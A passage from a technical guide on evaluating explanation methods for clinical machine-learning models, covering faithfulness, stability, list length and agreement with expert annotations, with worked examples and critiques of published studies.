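A newer method, ROAD (remove and debias), skips the retraining and fills deleted pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, used it to compare heatmaps for a prostate cancer model on 87 biopsies from ten patients. They wanted to replace occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and took 27 minutes per slide. With 10 to 50 percent of pixels deleted, three methods related to Grad-CAM did better than occlusion, and they took one to two minutes.

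However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry heatmaps. In the 2021 experiment with the 70 percent result, smoothing alone also improved one method's ROAR result. The winning methods in the prostate study all produce smooth maps, so the blur could explain part of their lead, at least over a rival that scores individual pixels.

### Predicting the model's behaviour from the explanation

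Deletion curves use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the contributions:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

I is a set of changes to the inputs, drawn at random many times, and φ·I = φ₁I₁ + φ₂I₂ + … is the change in output that the explanation predicts. Suppose an explanation predicts that the model's output will fall by 0.05 for each unit drop in lactate and by 0.01 for each drop of one breath per minute. If the software lowers lactate by 2 and breathing by 5, the predicted fall is 0.15. An actual fall of 0.14 gives a squared error of 0.0001, and an actual fall of 0.40 gives 0.0625. A perfect explanation scores zero and there is no upper limit, so an infidelity score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same model.

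Infidelity assumes that the evaluator has chosen sensible changes to the inputs and that φ is the change in output per unit of input. A SHAP contribution is a total, so the evaluator has to divide it by the input's difference from the reference value, or the result will be wrong. For example, if lactate is 3 units above the reference value and contributes 12 points, the evaluator has to enter 4 points per unit.

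Faithfulness correlation avoids the problem by ignoring scale. The software deletes many random sets S of features and calculates

faithfulness correlation = Corr( f(x) − f(x without S), Σ φᵢ for i in S )

A value near 1 means the sets with the largest total importance caused the largest drops, and a value near 0 means there was no relation. An explanation whose contributions are all ten times too big still gets 1, so this is a poor test for software that shows clinicians percentage points. The test also relies on deletion, so it has all the problems of choosing a filler.

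Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation. They work out from many patients how much each value of each feature tends to contribute, add up the contributions for new patients to get a prediction g(x), and compare it with the real output:

R² = 1 − Σ [ f(x) − g(x) ]² ÷ Σ [ f(x) − average f ]²

A score of 1 means that the explanation reproduces the model exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. The method needs no deletion, but it assumes that the inputs' effects add together. If a high lactate matters only when blood pressure is low, even the best additive explanation will score below 1, and part of that shortfall comes from the assumption.

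### Randomising the weights

If an explanation depends on what the model learned, replacing the model's weights (its internal numbers) with random ones should change it. The evaluator makes one heatmap with the trained weights θ and another with random weights θ′, and calculates

similarity = sim( φ(f_θ, x), φ(f_θ′, x) )

where *sim* can be a rank correlation or a measure of image similarity. In a good result the similarity drops to about that of two unrelated maps. In a bad result the map hardly changes, as happened with the maps that resembled an edge detector. The test is cheap, and it needs neither a filler nor labels, though it does need access to the inside of the model, which a vendor may refuse.

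Passing this test proves little, because a map made of fresh random noise each time would pass. The test also works only if the random weights changed the model's behaviour, so the evaluator should confirm that accuracy collapsed.

Lago and colleagues used both randomisation and deletion to test two methods related to Grad-CAM on their synthetic mammograms. Both methods' heatmaps changed when the researchers disturbed the model or the image, but masking the highlighted region reduced the model's accuracy only for Ablation CAM. Randomisation alone would not have revealed this difference. One example they present as high fidelity is harder to accept, because masking the brightest region changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction the same. In a deletion test that would be a bad result, since the model reached the same answer without the region marked as most important.

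### Checking against a transparent model

In a white-box check, the evaluator applies the explanation method to a model whose reasoning people can read. If a points table gives 3 points for high lactate and ignores the patient's ward, the explanation should give lactate a large share and the ward nothing. The score can be any distance between the true reasons e and the explanation, such as

error = Σ | eᵢ − φᵢ |

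An error of zero is a perfect score. A large error on a simple model is a good reason to drop the method. A small error is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the method may not work as well on a network with millions of weights.

The same trick can test the metrics. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured ones. For each image, they took the pixels the tree checked to reach its output as the true explanation. A working metric should have given these explanations a perfect score. They tested region deletion, faithfulness correlation, a similar metric that deletes one region at a time, and infidelity. All four failed, and the best was 30 percent off. The researchers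 concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

That may be slightly too harsh. The pixels were right by construction, but the researchers weighted them by the tree's impurity criterion, which reflects how well a split separated the training images. This can differ from how much a pixel affects the output for a particular image, so part of the 30 percent could come from the "perfect" explanations themselves.

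To test metrics without needing a perfect explanation, Selbæk and Hammer damaged real explanations, either by adding noise or by shuffling each feature's effects, so that a high lactate might get the contribution that belongs to a normal one. They then counted how often each metric gave the intact version the better score, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Metric | Small amount of noise | Large amount of noise | Shuffled effects |
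|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilding predictions (R²) | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |

Infidelity gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the contributions, and infidelity mostly tests sizes. They admit that the type of damage they chose suits their own metric. This is a weak defense of infidelity, because a faithfulness metric shouldn't give a better score to an explanation that assigns effects to the wrong values.

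### Whether the metrics agree

*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how faithfulness metrics ranked explanation methods. AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency correlated strongly with one another. Neither infidelity nor a monotonicity metric correlated with any other metric. The metrics that agreed all rely on removing inputs, so they could share the same errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

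In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on three kinds of model: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. The images came from ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs, and from ten MedMNIST medical datasets, including CT, retinal images, microscopy, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. They used six metrics: insertion, deletion, infidelity, a stability metric, and two scores that track how the model's predictions recover as a blurred image is restored. They included only images the model had classified correctly.

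The best method varied by model. Averaged over all six metrics, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked near the bottom on ViT-Base.

The faithfulness metrics disagreed badly, which the averages don't show. These are the areas for three methods on ResNet-50, with each method's rank among the 11 in brackets. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided IG adapts the path to the gradients, and random-direction IG uses random paths and serves as a lower bound.

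| Method | Photographs, insertion | Photographs, deletion | Breast ultrasound, insertion | Breast ultrasound, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 (1st) | 0.165 (11th) | 0.474 (11th) | 0.411 (1st) |
| Guided IG | 0.279 (7th) | 0.038 (1st) | 0.838 (6th) | 0.745 (3rd) |
| Random-direction IG | 0.149 (11th) | 0.082 (8th) | 0.868 (2nd) | 0.919 (11th) |

Grad-CAM was the best method on photographs by insertion and the worst by deletion, and the reverse was true on breast ultrasound. The intended lower bound came second of 11 on ultrasound by insertion. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and many of the gaps between methods are tiny. The deletion areas suggest another problem. They were above 0.9 for six of the 11 methods, so the model's average confidence stayed above 90 percent while the software removed the picture. The model probably classifies a blanked-out image as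 the class it had already predicted, in which case the test measures the effect of the filler more than the quality of the heatmaps.

Infidelity scores barely differed between the methods. On photographs with ResNet-50, they ranged from 0.075 to 0.090, with standard deviations of about 0.17. Kowsar and colleagues had rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This discards the original sizes of the attribution values, which infidelity tests, so the result may be weak evidence about the metric or the methods.

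The overall ranks need caution too. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives identical values for the two recovery scores in every ResNet-50 table, although one should measure confidence and the other correctness. The average rank therefore counts one result twice. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 model put practically every image in the same class. The finding that no method is best everywhere would probably still hold after a correction, but the advice on which method to use for which type of scan is much less certain.

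Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement is to be expected, because a heatmap or a list can be read as making different claims. It could mean that the model needed these features, that they were enough, or that the output will change by these amounts. Each claim calls for a different metric, which is another reason to start from the vendor's claim. This explains the split between insertion and deletion well, but it doesn't justify using a metric that fails to measure what it was designed to measure, as infidelity did with the shuffled explanations. An evaluator should therefore also damage a few explanations on purpose and check that the chosen metric gives them worse scores.

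### What to report

A faithfulness score cannot be interpreted without knowing the baseline, which is the set of values that replaced the deleted ones. Reporting the baseline as "median" is not precise enough, because the median of all inpatients differs from that of patients who had the medical test. A model with several types of input needs a baseline for each. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) specifies these for a model that combines a chest X-ray with clinical text and vital signs. The evaluator should also name the baseline that the explanation method used, since a method can gain an unfair advantage when the faithfulness test uses the same one. It is worth running the faithfulness test with at least two baselines. If the ranking reverses, as it did for A and B, the report should say so and not claim that one explanation is more faithful.

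The number and size of the deletion steps matter because AOPC is an average over steps. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) found that AOPC rose over the first 10 to 20 deletions and then fell, as smaller drops from later, less important pixels lowered the average. Two teams that stop at different points can't compare their scores. Scores also depend on whether the software includes the zero term, which is for the untouched input. If it leaves that term out and divides by four instead of five, explanation A's score rises from 0.43 to 0.54.

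Finally, the report should show how a random explanation scores on the same patients. Suppose the 24 possible orders of the four sepsis features average an AOPC of 0.29 when medians replace the deleted values. Explanation A's 0.30 is then hardly better than a random order, which readers couldn't tell from the 0.30 alone. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) makes this comparison on house-price data, where SHAP scored between 0.58 and 0.66 on a rank-based faithfulness measure and random attributions scored about 0. In clinical research, *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) compared ROAR results with random patterns for a model of brain recordings from autistic and non-autistic people.

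Explanation methods sometimes do worse than chance. Samek and colleagues found that gradient-based heatmaps scored below a random order on one set of photographs, although the same classifier's heatmaps did better than random, at least initially, on images like its training data. A hospital should therefore run the comparison on its own patients and report the average difference from random with a confidence interval. For heatmaps, random pixels are too weak a baseline because some tests give blurry heatmaps higher scores. A heatmap that the same method made for a different patient is a fairer baseline, since it is just as smooth but unrelated to the scan being explained.

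## Testing whether explanations are stable and concise

At two o'clock the sepsis software lists lactate as the main factor, and at three o'clock it lists breathing rate, although the patient and her score have hardly changed. Her nurse can't tell whether the model is now using different evidence or the explanation is unreliable. An evaluator can find out only by changing one thing at a time, because "stable" can refer to the results of four different tests.

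| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Metric | Common cause of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's data, slightly | Model and method | Maximum sensitivity | The method or the model reacts to tiny differences |
| Rerun | Nothing | Patient, model and method | Overlap of top factors or regions | Random sampling inside the method |
| Retraining | The random start of training | Patient, training data and method | Structural similarity | Several models fit the data equally well |
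| Method | The attribution method | Patient and model | Rank correlation | The methods calculate different things |

Most of these metrics would work for more than one test. The rerun test should come first, because it takes little effort and any random variation it reveals will also affect the other three. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP gives the same explanation every time for a logistic regression model. LIME, however, draws new randomly altered copies of the record on each run.

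### Four metrics and a worked example

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

The double bars stand for distance. If the contributions of lactate and breathing rate move from 12 and 8 points to 9 and 12, and the others stay the same, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Software can't try every x′, so it tries random ones and keeps the worst result, which means the true maximum may be higher. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also points out that explanation methods produce values in different ranges, which makes their scores hard to compare. Dividing by the size of the original explanation makes comparison easier.

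For heatmaps, overlap usually means intersection over union (IoU), the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. For lists, it can be the share of top factors that two lists have in common.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares heatmaps a and b one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] ÷ [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₐ_b is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. Two windows that are both black also score 1, so maps that are dark nearly everywhere can score high even if their bright spots are in different places. A baseline makes the score easier to interpret. The baseline in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) was the average SSIM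 of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the same method.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of n factors, where d is the difference between a factor's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose the software explains the surgical patient's score three times. The ranks below ignore plus and minus signs.

| Factor | Original | Rerun P | Rerun Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 3 | 1 |
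| Breathing rate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Temperature | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Age | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Σd²** | | **8** | **2** |
| **Spearman's ρ** | | **0.6** | **0.9** |
| **Top-three overlap** | | **3/3** | **2/3** |

P's Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Q has the higher correlation, but P has the higher overlap. If the screen shows three factors, Q is worse, because it replaces low blood pressure with a normal temperature, which counts against sepsis. If nurses act only on the first factor, P is worse. The metric should therefore match what the screen shows.

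The overlap should also be compared with chance. Two random orders of five factors share 60 percent of their top three on average, so Q's 67 percent is hardly better than chance. With 40 factors, random orders would share only 7.5 percent on average.

### Choosing realistic changes to the input

A good stability test varies the inputs in ways that happen in the hospital and that a clinician would consider irrelevant. For blood tests, the laboratory can supply the spread of results it gets when it measures one sample repeatedly. Breathing rate needs a larger margin of error because, if a nurse counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result, one missed breath changes the rate by two breaths per minute.

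For scans, the evaluator can compress images at the settings the hospital's archive uses, and imitate patient movement with slight shifts, rotations and blur. A lower radiation dose makes an X-ray grainier, so the evaluator should test the doses that the hospital's own machines deliver. Lago and colleagues varied dose and rotation on their synthetic mammograms, and the heatmaps fluctuated noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable. But one of their examples rotates the image by 50 degrees, far more than a patient would move during a mammogram. After any rotation, the evaluator has to rotate the heatmap back before scoring it, or a stable map will seem to have moved.

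If a tiny change makes the model rely on something else, as with the model that switches rules at 38.3 degrees, a faithful explanation has to change too, even if the output stays the same. A deletion test before and after the change can show whether the model now relies on something else. Suppose breathing rate has replaced lactate at the top of the explanation's list. If deleting breathing rate now lowers the score more than deleting lactate does, the new order correctly reflects the model. If deleting lactate still lowers the score more, the explanation method is at fault.

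### Natural and adversarial corruption of medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) applied the input test to ten attribution methods and eight networks, four convolutional and four transformers. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. For natural corruption, they lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs or added speckle, a grainy noise. For adversarial corruption, software searched for a nearly invisible change, at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, that would make the most important pixels look unimportant without changing the predicted class. This search takes a lot of computation, so they ran it on 100 images per method.

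These are the SSIM scores for one network, ResNet-50, on the skin photographs. The network was 91 percent accurate on clean images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

| Corruption | Model's accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |

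Grad-CAM++ performed well under lower contrast but badly under the adversarial changes. Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, partly because it did best on a pixel-by-pixel distance. Grad-CAM++ did better under natural corruption on another metric, which blurs both maps slightly so that a highlight moved by a pixel counts as nearly unchanged.

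The SmoothGrad scores are suspiciously constant. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may come from that noise and not from the corruption. Comparing two SmoothGrad explanations of the same clean image would settle this. If they also score about 0.6, the table shows very little about how SmoothGrad reacts to corrupted images.

JPEG compression and speckle also lowered the model's accuracy a lot, so the model must have changed its answer on many images, and some of the heatmaps should have changed too. The results for lower contrast are easier to interpret.

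Natural corruption matters more to most hospitals than adversarial attacks. The adversarial test is relevant when someone has a motive to manipulate explanations, for example to hide from an auditor that a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

### Retraining, and the problem with perfect stability

Suppose lactate and blood pressure carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on lactate, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on blood pressure. Any ranking that always places one factor above the other will be wrong about at least one of these models. Calling the factors tied avoids this error but leaves the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents this as a general limit for correlated features. In one of its experiments, 50 models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, and the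 order was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs. The figure rose to 37 percent when the patients in the test set also varied, so an evaluator should keep them fixed.

Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice on chest X-rays and compared the heatmaps from eight methods. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), SmoothGrad, which did best in the study of corrupted images, produced the least similar heatmaps across the two networks (SSIM 0.18), and XRAI produced the most similar (0.64). Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung directly agreed far better (0.98). SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an image, which can reduce the effect of noise in the image but can't remove a difference between two models.

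XRAI's result is less impressive than it looks. When Arun and colleagues randomised all the model's weights, XRAI's heatmaps still resembled the originals more than two random XRAI heatmaps resemble each other. XRAI groups pixels into regions by appearance before scoring the regions, which probably keeps its heatmaps similar whatever the model has learned.

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes has a maximum sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. The fake list that shows the same three signs beside every high score would therefore pass the input, rerun and retraining tests perfectly, although it is unrelated to the model. A stability score is useful only alongside a faithfulness score.

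Yeh and colleagues improved both stability and faithfulness by averaging explanations over slightly altered copies of each image. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, this cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But Sarpong and Commey see a remaining conflict between describing the model at one point and describing it across nearby points. For the model that switches rules at 38.3 degrees, averaging over similar patients would mix the reasons from both rules and give a wrong explanation for everyone near the threshold.

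### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly meant that the methods gave different top factors, ranked the factors differently or differed on whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all of them thought importance values from different methods were not comparable, which is a good reason to compare methods by rank.

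Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on non-clinical data: criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. Their disagreement depended partly on what counted as a feature. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

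The choice of explanation method can also determine which model looks stable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks on chest X-rays in two stages. They compared the heatmaps from the two stages on 2,430 X-rays that every network had classified correctly both times.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
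|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

The most stable network by overlap (IoU) is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The choice of metric matters even more than the choice of method, because with either method, ranking the three networks by the correlation between pixel values exactly reverses their order by overlap. This may be because a pixel counted as highlighted if it was above 20 percent of the maximum, so two broad maps could overlap a lot even if their brightest areas differed.

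Elangovan and Ting treat any change between the stages as instability, which is too strict because the second stage made the networks better at telling the diseases apart, and some heatmaps should have changed as a result. Still, they sensibly advise developers to name the attribution method in regulatory submissions and to validate the explanations again if they switch methods.

### Six metrics on patient records

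In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on four public healthcare datasets. Their six metrics were fidelity (how well an explanation reproduces the model's output), simplicity, consistency between methods, robustness to noise, and the precision and coverage of if–then rules. They applied LIME, SHAP and a rule-finding method called Anchors to random forests, which combine many decision trees. They also tested two models with built-in explanations, EBM and TabNet.

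| Dataset (records) | LIME–SHAP rank correlation | LIME reproduces the model's decision | Change after noise, LIME | Change after noise, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections (26,284) | 0.46 | 93% | 0.048 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (1,151) | 0.08 | 54% | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.16 | 98% | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Early diabetes (520) | 0.66 | 92% | 0.067 | 0.0002 |

LIME and SHAP barely agreed on the retinopathy data, possibly because LIME fit the model poorly there, reproducing its decisions only slightly more often than a coin toss would. But poor fit can't explain the breast cancer result, where LIME reproduced 98 percent of decisions and still ranked the factors very differently from SHAP.

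The last two columns show the total change in the contributions after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input. SHAP was much more stable than LIME, but LIME's score also includes variation between reruns unless the evaluator resets its random seed before each run. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the noise isn't clinically realistic. It can turn a "yes" coded as 1 into 1.01, and a change of 0.01 is trivial for a heart rate but large for a measurement that ranges from 0 to 0.05.

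TabNet had the best robustness score on breast cancer, and its explanations hardly changed. But it classified only 43 percent of those cases correctly, which makes it too inaccurate to use even though its explanations were stable.

The results for Anchors need checking. The paper prints two rules for one patient, from before and after noise was added. The first requires an age of at most 47.5 and the second an age above 58. A rule has to fit the patient it explains, and noise of this size can't raise a patient's age by ten years, so the two rules probably belong to different patients. If the same error affected the averages, Anchors may be more stable than its poor scores suggest.

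### How many factors to show

A short list is quicker to read but leaves more out. Markus and colleagues treat compactness as part of interpretability and completeness as part of fidelity, so shortening a list to improve interpretability can reduce fidelity.

Qureshi and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the factors whose contribution exceeds a set share of the largest contribution. The count depends heavily on this threshold. On the Caesarean data, SHAP's explanations averaged 3.9 factors at 10 percent and 18.1 at 1 percent. LIME's count often stopped at ten, which probably reflects a software setting rather than the model. On the breast cancer data, which has only 30 columns, EBM averaged 43.6 factors at 5 percent because it also counts pairs of factors.

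An evaluator can measure how much a shorter list leaves out by adding the absolute values of all the contributions and calculating the share that the displayed factors cover. The surgical patient's contributions of 12, 8, 5, −3 and 2 points give a total of 30.

| Factors shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share covered | 40% | 67% | 83% | 93% | 100% |

It is important to ignore the signs because omitted factors can cancel out. Here, the top three factors and the base value of 8 add up to 33, almost the real score of 32, only because the two omitted factors nearly cancel. A hospital could decide in advance that the list must cover at least 80 percent for 95 percent of patients, then use the shortest list that meets this requirement. If that takes fourteen factors, merging correlated measurements may shorten the list.

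Longer if–then rules tend to apply to fewer patients. On breast cancer, Anchors needed about two conditions per rule to reach 99 percent precision, and the average rule applied to 22 percent of patients. On retinopathy, at the strictest setting, it needed about 17 conditions per rule, and the average rule applied to only 1 percent of patients. Rules that long are hard to read, and they explain little beyond the individual patient.

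A strict limit on length can also make a list of factors less stable. If blood pressure ranks third with 5.0 points and temperature ranks fourth with 4.9, a tiny measurement error can swap them and change which one appears on a screen limited to three factors. The software could avoid this by showing the fourth factor whenever its contribution is nearly as large as the third's.

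## Comparing explanations with expert annotations

An evaluator can test faithfulness, stability and length without knowing any medicine, but to test plausibility, someone has to decide which parts of the scan or record are relevant. Experts usually do this in advance, and software then compares each explanation with their annotations.

### Collecting the annotations

The most precise annotation of a scan is an outline of the abnormality. Outlines take a long time to draw, so many experts draw boxes or ellipses instead, which include some healthy tissue. For example, a round lesion fills 79 percent of the smallest square box around it, so even a heatmap that highlights exactly the lesion will not match the box.

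A larger reference region makes the test easier to pass. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* uses an outline of both entire lungs as the reference region. A heatmap that highlights the healthy lung opposite the pneumonia can still overlap with that outline, so the score mainly shows whether the highlights fall inside the lungs.

Eye tracking collects annotations while radiologists do their normal work. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded where five radiologists looked while they dictated reports on 2,616 chest X-rays. The software timed every word, so researchers can match a finding in the report to the place where the radiologist was looking. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so gaze doesn't always show what they considered relevant.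 The equipment is also slightly inaccurate, and the researchers accepted an average error of up to 0.6 degrees, or about 7 millimetres on the screen. To check the gaze data, they also had the radiologists draw an ellipse around each abnormality and state how certain they were of it.

For a risk score, the annotation is a list of relevant factors. Suppose most of the doctors who review the surgical patient's record mark lactate, breathing rate, blood pressure and heart rate. If the software's top three factors are lactate, breathing rate and the time of the blood test, two of its three are on the doctors' list, and it has identified two of their four. The evaluator should report both figures, because a longer list usually includes more of the doctors' factors but also more irrelevant ones.

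Whatever the format, the experts should finish annotating before they see any explanations. A bright patch on the screen could easily influence where they draw.

### Intersection over union and the pointing game

The usual score is again intersection over union, this time between the heatmap and the annotation:

IoU = overlap ÷ (highlighted area + annotated area − overlap)

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical areas). If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights 150, 50 of which are in the lesion, the IoU is 50 ÷ (150 + 100 − 50) = 0.25.

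A heatmap has many shades, so someone has to choose how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. These are the results for the same heatmap at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Highlighted pixels | Overlap | IoU | Share of highlights inside the lesion | Share of lesion highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 150 | 50 | 0.25 | 33% | 50% |
| Stricter | 80 | 45 | 0.33 | 56% | 45% |
| Very strict | 30 | 28 | 0.27 | 93% | 28% |

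The stricter threshold raises the score by a third, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed. A vendor could try 20 thresholds and report the best score. To prevent this, the evaluator can choose the threshold on separate scans, or average the IoU over many thresholds, as Qin and colleagues did when they compared their heatmaps with the REFLACX ellipses. They also checked whether each heatmap matched the ellipse better than a shifted copy did. This is a good baseline, but they had only 24 cases, too few to conclude much about any one disease.

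Some papers report the Dice coefficient, which is 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). The IoU scores of 0.25 and 0.33 become Dice scores of 0.40 and 0.50. For a single image, Dice adds no information beyond IoU, but its higher values make the same overlap look better.

The pointing game avoids the threshold by using only the brightest point of each heatmap. A point inside the annotation counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. This is a fair test of whether a heatmap directs the radiologist to roughly the right place, but large structures in predictable positions are easy to hit. For enlarged hearts, a dot placed where the middle of the heart usually is would score well without any model, so the evaluator should also score other patients' heatmaps against the same annotations.

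### How closely experts agree

In the REFLACX project, all five radiologists annotated some of the same X-rays. Their ellipses had an average IoU of 0.75 for an enlarged heart, but only about 0.37 for consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. A heatmap that scores 0.37 for consolidation therefore matches a radiologist about as well as another radiologist would, though both would fall below a pass mark of 0.5.

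*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), an influential earlier benchmark, compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others outlined them independently. The methods and the second group were both scored against the first group's outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its IoU was 24 percent lower than the three radiologists' and its hit rate was 29 percent lower. It did worst on small or irregular abnormalities, which is unsurprising given how coarse its maps are. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76 percent lower.

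An accurate model can still have badly placed heatmaps. Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, were among the findings the model classified best, but Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device only 36 percent of the time.

For consolidation, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double the radiologists'. This is probably because radiologists disagree about the edges of consolidation, so a broad, smooth area can match one expert's outline better than another expert's careful drawing does. Agreement between experts is therefore a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists' hit rate for any finding.

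Later researchers have used the same outlines to test new designs. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divided each X-ray into 64 squares, had a network classify each square separately, and averaged the results. This was about as accurate as a standard network and raised the average hit rate from 0.376 with Grad-CAM to 0.485, though the brightest point still missed the abnormality about half the time. *Saliency-Bench* applies IoU and the pointing game to eight datasets, including disease and cancer images. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* found that IoU varied substantially between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, so a published score for a type of network is a poor substitute for testing the copy that the hospital will use.

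### The Explainability Failure Ratio

An average IoU can hide a few heatmaps that are completely wrong. In *Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)*, Venugopal, Takhar and colleagues (2020) proposed counting these heatmaps individually. They considered only true positives, where the model correctly reports a disease, because developers rarely examine the cases their model gets right.

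Software first checks whether the explanation overlaps with the radiologist's box. If it doesn't, an expert looks for a clinical reason. In a brain scan of a stroke, for example, the model might highlight the blocked artery and not the damaged tissue that the radiologists marked. That is a sensible explanation, so it doesn't count as a failure. If the expert can't find a reason, it does:

EFR = unexplained failures ÷ true positives

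Venugopal and colleagues tested two systems on 157 X-rays with consolidation. A pneumonia detector found 90 of them with 2 failures, an EFR of 2.2 percent. A version of the CheXNeXt network found 120 with 16 failures, an EFR of 13.3 percent. The researchers concluded that the pneumonia detector was more explainable, although it missed more cases.

That conclusion is doubtful. The pneumonia detector draws boxes with one set of networks and classifies the image with a separate part, so a well-placed box may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. CheXNeXt also found 30 more cases, which may have been harder to localise. Comparing only the X-rays that both systems classified correctly would have been fairer.

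The EFR is still a useful addition to IoU because it allows for good reasons that the annotators didn't mark. However, it requires a human in the loop, and its result depends on how readily the expert accepts a reason, so a second expert should judge the same cases independently.

### When an implausible heatmap is correct

The main objection to all of these scores is that they can penalise an explanation for accurately describing a bad model. Suppose one of the hospital's scanners prints a label in the corner of each X-ray, and staff use that scanner mostly for very ill patients. A model could learn to predict pneumonia from the label. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label and get an IoU of 0. A developer who picks the attribution method with the highest IoU may then choose one that hides the problem.

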